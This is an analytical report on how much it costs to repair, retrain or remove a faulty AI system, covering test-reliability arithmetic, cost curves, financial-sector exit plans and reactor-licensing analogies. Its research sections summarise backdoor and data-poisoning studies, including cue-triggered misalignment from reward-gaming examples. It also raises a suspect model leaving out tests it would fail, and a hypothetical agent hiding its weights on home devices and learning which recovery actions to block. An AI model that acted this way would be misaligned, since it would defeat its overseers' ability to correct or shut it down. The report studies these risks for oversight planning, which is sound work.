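The growth rate of these costs is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run a year after Grok 4 would cost about \$1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database and shows a slower rise, with the cost of the most expensive run growing about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly twofold a year, and still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The database covers only some models, so the most expensive run overall may have cost more.

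However, repeating an old training run gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so repeating Grok 4's training a year later would cost about \$330 million. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle repeat the run in a week if its owner used it for nothing else.

A large developer could afford this. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so \$490 million is less than five days of that spending. But the same amount is more than three times what MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent on computing for research and development in a year.

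### Why one attempt is not the whole price

The final training run accounts for a small part of the compute spending needed to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Most of the rest went on things like experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. A developer repairing a model can reuse much of what it learned from that work. But if the training method caused the fault, the developer has to redo some of the experiments, and the repair could cost several times as much as the final run.

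The developer may also need more than one attempt. Suppose that an attempt costs \$200 million and has an even chance of producing a sound model. Sound models always pass the test that follows, and the test catches 80% of faulty ones. The developer keeps trying until a model passes. Each attempt passes with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6,$$

so the expected bill is \$200 million divided by 0.6, or about \$333 million. Of that 0.6, faulty models that slipped through account for 0.1, so a model that passes is still faulty with probability 1/6.

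This repair can therefore never do better than 5/6, or about 0.83. If the required probability of success, $p$, is 0.90, it doesn't qualify, however many attempts the developer pays for. A deadline lowers the probability further:

| Attempts that fit before the deadline | Average bill | Largest possible bill | Chance of ending with a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$200 million | \$200 million | 0.50 |
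| 2 | \$280 million | \$400 million | 0.70 |
| 3 | \$312 million | \$600 million | 0.78 |
| No limit | \$333 million | No maximum | 0.83 |

To reach 0.90, the developer needs a test that catches about 89% of faulty models. The expected cost then rises to \$360 million, plus the price of the better test, because the developer rejects more models and has to try again. With a perfect test, it would be \$400 million. A weak test makes repair look cheaper because it lets the developer stop too soon.

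The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the diagnosis has an even chance of being right, and that every attempt works if it is right and none does if it is wrong. A developer with the wrong diagnosis needs five attempts on average before a faulty model passes the test. The expected cost is then \$600 million, and the model that passes is faulty half the time. In this example, sound models always pass, so one failed test proves that the diagnosis was wrong, and the developer should reconsider it before spending another \$200 million. A real test sometimes rejects sound models, so the decision would be less obvious.

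### Whether repairs hold

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early experiment on correcting a model, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A hidden response to a cue like this is called a backdoor. Standard safety training failed to remove it, most clearly in the largest models. Training a model on prompts that had provoked its bad behaviour could teach it to recognise the real cue more precisely. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor deliberately, and the models they used are now several generations old.

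Later work suggests that faults which arise in less contrived ways can also remain after correction and reappear in response to a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier experiments by Dubiński on models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow bad behaviour. Repairs such as mixing in harmless data and training further on good behaviour suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training.

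Clarke and colleagues then tested how adding clean data changes the effect of poisoned data, meaning examples that carry an unwanted trait. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. After training on a mixture of those lists and 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. In a smaller open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

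Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear whether German goes with the task or with the name. Training takes the easier route and links it to the task, which has no effect on an ordinary question. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name is left to explain it. In their simplified statistical model, the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present is

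$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, $L$ is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean ones of the same kind. Unrelated clean data, with $q = 0$, leaves it at 0.03.

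The effect was smaller but more worrying when the trait was misalignment. Here the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work was scored, under an instruction that asked only for a passing score. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, against 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but under an ordinary instruction it was only 4.5%. (These figures take each run at its worst point.)

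An engineer therefore can't show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on only that batch, and a test with ordinary prompts could miss the resulting fault. If testers don't know the cue, the test in the \$200 million example might catch almost no faulty models, in which case a model that passed would have a nearly 50% chance of being faulty.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data from the start rather than repairing a model that already had a backdoor, so their results don't show that further training on clean data makes faults worse. They also used small models, and in nearly all their language-model experiments they trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. In most of the runs where they did train all of Gemma's weights, the German answers disappeared again later in training. So some trained-in faults fade, but nobody can reliably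 predict which ones will.

### Models built from a faulty one

Developers and customers often build new models from existing ones. They may adapt a model's weights to a task, or train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Repairing the original does not change these derived models. Each derived model's owner has to rebuild it from the repaired original or repair it separately, and then test it.

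A derived model can inherit a fault through data that looks harmless, as the German answers show, though this kind of transfer seems to require that both models start from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues describe a possible case, which they have not tested, that would be difficult to detect. If a company distils several specialised models into one and one of them is faulty, its answers would act as poisoned data and the others' answers as clean data. The new model might then misbehave only in the faulty model's subject.

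The original developer may also have no control over the derived model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil it. If MiniMax's models had learned a fault from Claude's answers, Anthropic could have repaired Claude but not MiniMax's models.

Suppose a faulty model has 40 derived models and redoing each one costs \$5 million. That adds \$200 million, as much as another attempt at repairing the original. Owners of derived models who start as soon as the repaired original passes its test also take a one-in-six risk of building on a model that is still faulty. If they wait for more evidence, their own faulty models stay in use longer.

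### Repairing a model without AI's help

Developers now use their own models for much of the work that repairing a model would involve. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's production code in June, while The Decoder puts the share above 90%. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved Claude in some way, and around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

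If the developer suspects these models have the fault, it may have to set them aside during the repair. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On that estimate, working without AI would at most double the time staff need, so a repair with 40 days of staff work and 60 days of computing would take at most 140 days instead of 100.

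That may be too optimistic. Staff would have to work on code that Claude wrote and that they may not know well. For some tasks the difference is also much larger than twofold. The Decoder reports that Claude delivered more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software in April 2026, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Claude's share of the research is also rising so quickly that an estimate from August may already be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

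The developer could use an older model or a rival's instead, and lose less time. But an older model from the same company might share the fault. Continuing to use the suspect model is riskier still. If it helps write the tests, it might leave out the ones it would fail, and the developer would go on believing that the tests caught 80% of faulty models.

### When correction is cheaper

Suppose the hospitals using the scheduling model require a 0.90 chance of success and the developer has the better test. A repair then costs \$360 million on average, while replacing the model costs \$2 million per hospital. If the model can safely stay in service in the meantime, correction is cheaper once more than 180 hospitals use it, because the developer pays for the repair only once. By raising the cost of removal, integration makes correction more attractive. This comparison leaves out the copies on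 outside servers, which a repair wouldn't affect.

If the hospitals have to switch the model off during the repair, repairing it is only slightly cheaper than replacing it. They need 1.8 attempts on average, at 60 days each, so they go without the model for 108 days. At \$5 million a day they lose \$540 million, which brings the total to \$900 million, compared with \$950 million for replacement. If an attempt takes more than about 66 days, replacement is cheaper. The original deadline of 60 days allows only one attempt, and its 50% chance of success is too low.

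Another advantage of removal is that it needs no diagnosis. The Pentagon could replace Claude without anyone knowing how training had shaped it. Removal may be the only action that reaches a high $p$ when a good substitute is ready, or when a fault might appear only in response to a cue that nobody knows.

If the model is repaired instead of removed, a weak test of the repair saves the developer money, but the hospitals that are its customers bear the risk that the repair failed. The hospitals or their regulator therefore have good reason to run their own tests.

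## Whether the cost curve can be estimated

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues published a dollar scale for loss-of-control scenarios, the closest anyone has come to plotting the cost of recovery. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to price. They used existing estimates of similar disasters for half of those and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

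They gave each scenario two scores. Severity measures how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more harm and halting whatever it has already set off. Both scores come from the formula

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})},$$

which gives 0 for a cost of \$1 and 100 for \$550 trillion. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

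Stix and colleagues divide this scale into three degrees. "Deviation" covers easily contained events that cost less than about \$1.4 billion, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Even the cheapest costs about \$30 billion, but this may only be because people rarely write scenarios about small accidents.

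The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost \$1 billion or more, a figure Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used \$100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the boundary could reasonably be more than ten times lower. Apollo Research's own summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes the degrees as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

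The main problem with estimating the cost of recovery is that the severity and persistence scores are the same number. The scenarios hardly ever describe how people would stop the system, so Stix and colleagues used the severity estimate for persistence too. They argue that harm which takes longer to interrupt usually costs more, as with blackouts and recessions, and that severity and persistence are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

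They may be right about those 12, but the equivalence fails for the cases that matter most here. Recovering from the hypothetical hospital scheduling model cost \$0.95 billion or \$4.95 billion, depending on the required probability of success. Those costs would give the model a persistence score of 61 or 66 even if it had harmed nobody. Conversely, an agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts in a minute and then stopped would get a high persistence score, although there would be nothing left to interrupt.

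Nobody appears to have published a cost curve for an AI system since then. Gruetzemacher intends his three classes of containment to differ in severity by roughly a factor of ten, but gives no costs for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists dependence as one of the things that determine people's capacity to intervene, but doesn't measure it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a mathematical model of companies that buy AI. The model includes a switching cost $s$ and divides the share of any harm for which a customer can get compensation by $1 + s$, but $s$ is an assumption. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites scenarios for AI accidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, but these are again costs of harm.

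### Outages and rehearsals

Outages happen anyway, so they provide data without the need for experiments. European financial firms have to record theirs under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law meant to keep banks and insurers running when their technology fails. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). DORA's supporting rules include guidelines on adding up the costs and losses from major incidents, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025). An analyst could use such records to estimate the running loss.

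Outages are short, and scaling up their costs can give the wrong figure for a longer removal. If a six-hour outage of the hospital model cost \$250,000, scaling up to sixty days, which is 240 times as long, would give a loss of \$60 million. The loss assumed for sixty days was \$150 million, which is higher because schedulers can postpone a morning's work much more easily than a month's. Scaling up can also overestimate the loss, as it would from the first two days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, when the losses were largest. Forced removals, like the Pentagon's removal of Claude, last longer, but they are rare.

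An organisation can also deliberately switch a system off and time the recovery. Such drills are the only method that directly measures the probability of success. To show with 95% confidence that a withdrawal works at least 90% of the time, the hospitals would need 29 successful drills in a row, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. To show that it works at least 99% of the time, they would need 299, which would take about 25 years at one drill a month. One drill at each of the 400 hospitals would provide enough data within a month, but only if failures at different hospitals were independent. They would not be independent if, for example, nobody had revoked a password that worked at every hospital, which could make all 400 withdrawals fail on the same day.

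Managers also tend to hold drills at quiet times, with the right staff on duty and the supplier on the phone, so the results are closer to the lowest cost of recovery than to a typical one. A surprise drill on a busy Monday would be more informative, but few hospitals would agree to it because it would disrupt patients' treatment.

### Estimates built from an inventory

Engineers can estimate the replacement cost by listing everything that connects to the system and pricing each item. Suppose a hospital has 12 connections, and rebuilding each takes 800 hours at \$125 an hour, for a total of \$1.2 million. Adding \$300,000 for new approvals and \$500,000 for training gives the \$2 million per site assumed earlier.

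The hospital can use this method without waiting for an accident, and can then change the connections that turn out to be expensive. But people leave connections off the list. If there are really 15, the cost is at least \$2.3 million, and probably more, because the missing ones also tend to lack documentation.

A US programme to remove Chinese telecommunications equipment illustrates how far off such estimates can be. In 2020 the government began requiring smaller carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a threat to national security. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collected the carriers' own estimates and in September 2020 reported a total of about \$1.8 billion. Congress provided \$1.9 billion. When carriers applied for the money in early 2022, they asked for \$5.6 billion. The FCC accepted \$4.98 billion of that as reasonable, which was 2.7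 times the original estimate.

Part of the increase came from Congress, which had meanwhile allowed larger carriers to apply. Carriers also had a reason to request large amounts, since the government was paying. The \$4.98 billion is the FCC's estimate of what carriers could claim, which may differ from what they end up spending. The factor of 2.7 therefore probably overstates the pure forecasting error, but the first estimate was still poor.

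The low estimate also slowed the removal. The FCC could cover only about 40% of the approved costs until Congress provided the missing \$3.08 billion in December 2024, and many carriers asked for more time in the meantime. An organisation that sets aside too little for removing an AI system might similarly miss its deadline, even if the removal would have worked with full funding.

AI systems are easier to remove in one respect, because replacing software doesn't require workers to climb towers. But the carriers could count their antennas, while a hospital's managers may not know about every spreadsheet that relies on a model's output or every agent that employees have built.

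### Losses that spread between industries

If a widely used system stopped working, firms that had never used it would lose money too. Economists estimate such effects with input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed to record what each industry buys from the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing an AI system directly costs the finance industry 10% of its output. Retailers don't use the system but need payments to go through, so they lose 0.3% of their output for every 1% that finance loses. Finance in turn loses 0.1% for every 1% that retailers lose. If $q_f$ and $q_r$ are the shares of output that finance and retail lose, then

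$$q_f = 0.10 + 0.1\,q_r \quad\text{and}\quad q_r = 0.3\,q_f.$$

The solution is a loss of 10.3% of output for finance and 3.1% for retail. If each industry produces \$1 billion a day, the total loss is \$134 million a day, compared with \$100 million if the analyst counts only the direct loss.

Real input-output tables record payments, which are a poor guide to dependence on AI. A bank might pay \$2 million a year for a model that checks billions of dollars' worth of transactions. The analyst would have to replace the payments with estimates, based on outages or expert judgment, of how much work stops if the model becomes unavailable. The method also assumes that firms can't change what they buy, so it overstates the losses in a long disruption, when firms find other suppliers.

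Another limitation is that this kind of model only adds losses together. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research finding that firms relying on the same AI providers can face shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. If finance and retail lost the same system at the same time, the model would add their two losses. The actual total might be larger, because the two industries would be less able to help each other and would be competing for the same engineers.

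### Expert judgement

When there are no data, analysts can ask experts for estimates, preferably in a way that tests how accurate the experts are. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for every question, including some whose answers the analyst already knows. Experts whose ranges on those questions usually contain the right answer, without being too wide to be useful, get more weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

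This method works for any part of the cost curve, including parts no organisation has reached, but it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real ones. An expert who knows how long banks take to change their accounting software may know little about removing an AI system that half the economy uses. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risks. They also say it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts even for more conventional risk models.

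Experts are sometimes too pessimistic, as they were in their forecasts for the Pentagon's removal of Claude, so a range based on expert judgement should extend below the central estimate as well as above it.

### What financial regulators already collect

European banks already gather some of the data an analyst would need. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical functions, they also need a documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plan, which must cover moving the service to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting the business. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

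The register's official template, also on EUR-Lex, has questions that come close to the cost of recovery:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How replaceable is the supplier? | Not at all, with high complexity, with medium complexity, easily |
| Is there an exit plan? | Yes, no |
| How hard would it be to take the service back in-house? | Easy, difficult, highly complex |
| What would be the impact of stopping the service? | Low, medium, high, not assessed |
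| How soon does the firm aim to restore the function? | Number of hours |

None of the answers in the register is a sum of money. The number of hours is a target, so a firm can write "4" without ever having restored anything in four hours. The register would be far more useful for estimating the cost curve if it also had columns for the estimated cost of replacement and the time the firm needed to recover in its last test.

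Regulators already use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would threaten the whole sector. Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* says that authorities collected them in April and May 2025 and named 19 critical suppliers that November. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the selection started from the registers, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) lists replaceability among the criteria. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials indicated at a meeting in Paris in December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct supervision.

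Adding up the banks' exit plans would still not give the cost for the sector, because each bank plans as if it were the only one leaving. Suppose 300 banks all intend to move to the same alternative supplier, each move takes three months, and the supplier can handle 30 at a time. The first 30 banks will finish in three months, but the other 270 will take longer than they planned, and the last will finish after 30 months, even though each plan was reasonable on its own.

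Large banks write resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how authorities could wind them down without a bailout or a wider crisis. In the United States, these plans identify the operations that must continue and estimate how much cash and capital the bank would need during the wind-down. An equivalent plan for an AI system would list the services that depend on it, who could take them over, and what that would cost.

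Bank regulators do not take such plans on trust. In 2016, US regulators jointly rejected those of five of the country's eight largest banks. Even a sound plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, partly because they feared the plan would spread the crisis. Authorities might be just as reluctant to carry out the lowest-cost recovery action for an AI system if nobody had tried it at the scale required.

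### Two curves through the same points

All these methods work best at the level of use people have already reached. To estimate the cost at higher levels, analysts have to extend the curve, and very different curves can fit the same data.

Suppose that removing AI from a sector costs \$1 billion when it does 10% of the sector's tasks, and \$2.3 billion when it does 20%. One simple possibility is a power law, in which every doubling of AI's share multiplies the cost by 2.3. Another is

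$$C = \frac{8.85\,s}{1 - s/0.867},$$

where $s$ is the share of tasks and $C$ is in billions of dollars. This curve has a limit. As $s$ approaches 0.867, the cost goes to infinity, perhaps because too few people who know the work are left to keep the sector going during the removal.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Power law | Curve with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$1.0 billion | \$1.0 billion |
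| 20% | \$2.3 billion | \$2.3 billion |
| 30% | \$3.7 billion | \$4.1 billion |
| 40% | \$5.3 billion | \$6.6 billion |
| 60% | \$8.6 billion | \$17 billion |
| 80% | \$12 billion | \$92 billion |
| 90% | \$14 billion | Infinite |

Waiting for a third measurement doesn't help much, because at 30% the curves differ by less than a tenth, and the Huawei estimates were off by far more than that. The curves differ by a factor of two only at 60%, by which time the sector would already be heavily dependent.

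An error of about 4% in one measurement can also change whether AI could do 80% of the work and still be removable, according to the estimated curve. If the cost at 20% were \$2.2 billion instead of \$2.3 billion, the same kind of curve would stay finite at every share below 100%, and the cost at 80% would be \$22 billion. If the cost at 20% were \$2.4 billion, the curve would become infinite at 70%.

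Models fitted to the same real data can also disagree about recovery. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fitted four models of skill loss to seven average mathematics scores, from 2003 to 2022, from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The models explained between 82% and 92% of the variation. Three of them predict that people's skills would return if AI were removed. The fourth, which the researchers developed themselves, fitted best and predicts that skills would barely recover once they had fallen below a certain level.

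The best of the other three models was only slightly worse on the statistical measure they used. They also fitted their own model to 102 scores from 15 countries, which gives more precise estimates of its parameters. But the data track the spread of the internet and smartphones, and nobody in these countries took the technology away, so the scores can't show what happens after a removal, which is where the models' predictions differ.

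To choose between curves, analysts need to know how the sector works, such as how many people can still do the job by hand, how long it takes to train more, and whether a rival system could replace the current one. If a good substitute is always available, there may be no limit.

### Emergencies, linked drivers and resistance

Nearly all the evidence concerns planned removals. The Pentagon kept Claude during the changeover, and carriers could keep using Huawei equipment until they had replaced it. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service. If an AI system is doing harm, people may not want to keep it running during a transition.

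The hospital example shows how the gap between planned and emergency removal could grow. Each time the hospitals doubled their use of the model, the replacement cost, the first day's loss and the wait for a substitute all doubled as well. Continuing that pattern gives:

| Use of the model | Planned removal | Emergency removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original level | \$0.8 billion | \$0.95 billion |
| 2 times | \$1.6 billion | \$2.2 billion |
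| 4 times | \$3.2 billion | \$5.6 billion |
| 8 times | \$6.4 billion | \$16 billion |

An emergency adds less than a fifth to the cost at the original level and 150% at eight times that level. The total cost in an emergency rises by a factor of 2.3 with the first doubling, as in the sector example, and is about 17 times the original after three doublings. It would be 12 times the original under the power law and 92 times under the curve with a limit, so three plausible mechanisms lead to different estimates.

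Analysts also have trouble telling the causes apart, because integration, dependence and the number of copies tend to rise together. Suppose hospitals with twice as many connections to the model also give it twice as much work, and lose four times as much in an emergency. If the loss is proportional to both, halving only the connections cuts it by half. An analyst who looked only at connections might expect a cut of three quarters. The most useful cases are those in which one cause is present without the others, as dependence was during the Italian ban.

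The cost curve is hardest to estimate for a system that works against its own removal. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that splits up its weights and hides them on many people's home devices, along with a program that restarts the agent when it detects signs that authorities are relaxing containment. The cost of recovery would jump that day, even though people were using the system no more than the day before. He also describes a short window in which a capable system already operates independently but hasn't yet spread. Such a jump could not be predicted from a cost curve based on years of gradual integration.

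Drills with a cooperative system are also weak evidence about this case, and a system that could read the reports of those drills might learn which recovery actions to block. If it also made copies faster than people could remove them, the cost would be infinite, regardless of the drill results. Gruetzemacher offers a possible upper limit on the cost. He thinks that replacing the network and computing hardware would make people almost completely confident that the threat was gone. The limit would then be the price of that hardware plus the losses while people went without it, provided that they could still replace it.

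### How wide the ranges should be

Analysts can now estimate the cost of a planned removal of a cooperative system from one organisation, at roughly the present level of use. They can estimate the replacement cost from an inventory and the time by rehearsing the removal. The rest of the curve needs wider ranges or a different kind of answer. The ranges below have widths chosen by judgement and are meant to contain the true cost about four times in five.

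| What analysts are estimating | Suggested range |
|---|---|
| Planned removal from one organisation, at today's level of use | Half to 3 times the central estimate |
| Emergency removal from one organisation, at today's level of use | A third to 5 times |
| Emergency removal from a whole sector, at today's level of use | A tenth to 10 times |
| Removal at several times today's level of use | A separate figure for each plausible curve |
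| Removal of a system that resists | A minimum cost, and a probability that no action works |

Only the top row is based on real cases, and there are two of them. The Huawei programme cost 2.7 times its first estimate, and the Pentagon needed about half the time one contractor predicted. An emergency adds the running loss. If the first day's loss and the wait for a substitute were both twice as large as expected, the running loss would be four times the estimate. If a whole sector is affected, queues for the same supplier could make the wait ten times as long, as they did for the last of the 300 banks.

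An average cost would be meaningless for a system that resists, because even a small chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. An analyst could instead report, for example, that recovery would cost at least \$5 billion and that there is a 20% chance that no available action would work.

Changes in the cost may be easier to estimate than its level. If an inventory misses a fifth of the cost every year, each year's figure is too low, but the percentage growth from one year to the next is still right. This stops being true if the missing share grows, which could easily happen as employees connect more agents without telling anyone.

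## Whether cost thresholds work better than a yes/no end state

A cost threshold is a cost of recovery at which somebody has agreed in advance to act, for example by testing a substitute or no longer adding customers. A yes/no end state also sets a threshold, but only one, usually at or near the point where recovery becomes impossible. A range from a tenth to ten times the central estimate is too wide for a budget, but it may be narrow enough for a decision. If officials would act at \$5 billion and the whole range lies above that, they don't need a better estimate.

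### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows both kinds of threshold on one graph. For each cost $x$, it gives how many events a year people should expect with a cost of recovery above $x$. Insurers draw such curves for storms and earthquakes. If events of type $i$ happen $f_i$ times a year and cost $C_i$ to recover from, always with the same required probability of success and the same deadline, then the curve is

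$$\lambda(x) = \sum_i f_i\,P(C_i > x).$$

The yearly frequency of events that cost more than $x$ to recover from, $\lambda(x)$, never rises as $x$ grows, because every event that costs more than \$10 billion also costs more than \$1 billion. It doesn't have to fall to zero, and the level at which it flattens out, $\lambda(\infty)$, is the yearly frequency of irrecoverable events. If the end state is "irrecoverable", a yes/no metric measures only $\lambda(\infty)$.

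An event tree already contains much of what an analyst needs to draw the curve. In the invented tree for the company with the rogue agent, the host cut the agent off 0.045 times a year and failed to do so another 0.005 times. Suppose half the host's successes took ten minutes and cost almost nothing, the other half took four months and cost \$200 million, and nothing else works if the host fails. Events costing more than \$100 million then happen 0.0225 + 0.005 = 0.0275 times a year, or about once in 36 years, compared with once in 200 years for the failures alone.

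Here are two more invented systems, which a yes/no metric can't tell apart:

| Cost of recovery | How often System A exceeds it | How often System B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | Once in 500 years | Once in 10 years |
| \$10 billion | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 25 years |
| \$100 billion | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| Any amount (irrecoverable) | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

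Over 30 years, System A has a 0.6% chance of at least one event above \$100 billion, and System B has a 26% chance.

It is tempting to summarise each curve by the average cost per year, which is the area under it:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda(x)\,dx.$$

This area is infinite whenever irrecoverable events are possible, as they are for both systems, so it can't be used to compare them. It is more useful to report the frequency of irrecoverable events separately and average the cost of the rest. Suppose we count each event costing \$1 billion to \$10 billion as \$3 billion, each costing \$10 billion to \$100 billion as \$30 billion, and each larger but still recoverable event as \$300 billion. Recoverable events then cost an average of about \$44 million a year for System A and \$4 billion a year for System B.

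Analysts have to publish both numbers. If all of System B's recoverable events above \$100 billion became irrecoverable, the average annual cost of the remaining recoverable events would fall to about \$1.1 billion, which would look like an improvement if published alone.

### Farmer's curve and reactor licensing

In the 1960s, nuclear engineers moved from a yes/no rule towards a curve. Regulators had required reactors to withstand a list of "design basis" accidents and tended to dismiss worse ones as not credible. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that this was arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed considering the whole range of accidents, and drew a line that set the highest acceptable probability for each size of radioactive release. He made the line stricter for large releases because he believed the public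 minds one large accident more than many small ones.

A similar limit for the cost of recovery could take the form

$$\lambda(x) \le \frac{k}{x^a},$$

where $k$ sets how strict the limit is overall and $a$ sets how much stricter it gets as costs rise. With $a = 1$, an event ten times as expensive has to be ten times as rare. Suppose the limit allows costs above \$1 billion once in 10 years. It then allows costs above \$10 billion once in 100 years and above \$100 billion once in 1,000. System A meets this limit, while System B fails it at both of the higher costs. With $a = 1.5$, the limit at \$100 billion is once in 10,000 years, and System A fails too. No amount of engineering can settle which value of $a$ is right, since it depends on how much people mind large losses.

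In *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed a method based on a similar curve for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. An applicant estimates how often each accident sequence would happen and what radiation dose it would give someone at the site boundary over 30 days, then plots the two against a target line. Applicants use the line to decide which accidents and equipment need the most attention. A sequence counts as significant if cautious estimates of its frequency and dose reach 1% of the target, unless the dose is trivial. The NRC stresses that the line is neither an acceptance criterion nor a legal limit.

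An applicant could get around a limit on single sequences by splitting one sequence into ten rarer ones, so the method also limits totals. For example, all sequences together may exceed a dose of 100 millirem at the site boundary no more than once a year, which is a limit on one point of an exceedance curve.

TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming is the first power reactor to go through this process. The NRC (2026) authorised its construction permit in March. The agency's new licensing rules, which it describes in *Part 53*, are largely based on the same method but are still vague about where the threshold should be. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" to demonstrate an appropriate level of safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the NRC introduced these metrics without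 a clear baseline and never defined a single standard for "safe enough".

The nuclear precedent therefore supports using a curve to decide what to examine more than it supports using one to pass or fail a system. Reactors are also easier to analyse this way, because physicists can calculate the dose from a given release, whereas the cost of recovering control of an AI system depends on how thousands of organisations have arranged their work.

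### When stopping no longer pays

A threshold seems less arbitrary if it comes from a decision that somebody has to make. Suppose an AI system will do harm worth $H$ with probability $q$ unless people stop it. If they leave it alone, they should expect to lose $qH$. If they try to stop it, they pay the cost of recovery $C$, and with probability $1 - p$ the attempt fails and they face the same risk as before. Their expected loss is then $C + (1-p)\,qH$. Stopping is the less costly choice as long as

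$$C < p\,q\,H.$$

Stopping the system is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it prevents exceeds the recovery cost $C$. With a 10% chance of \$20 billion in harm and a recovery action that is nearly certain to work, the limit on $C$ is \$2 billion.

Now let $C$ start at \$1 billion and grow by 8% a month as more software comes to depend on the system. It reaches the limit after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.08} \approx 9.0 \text{ months.}$$

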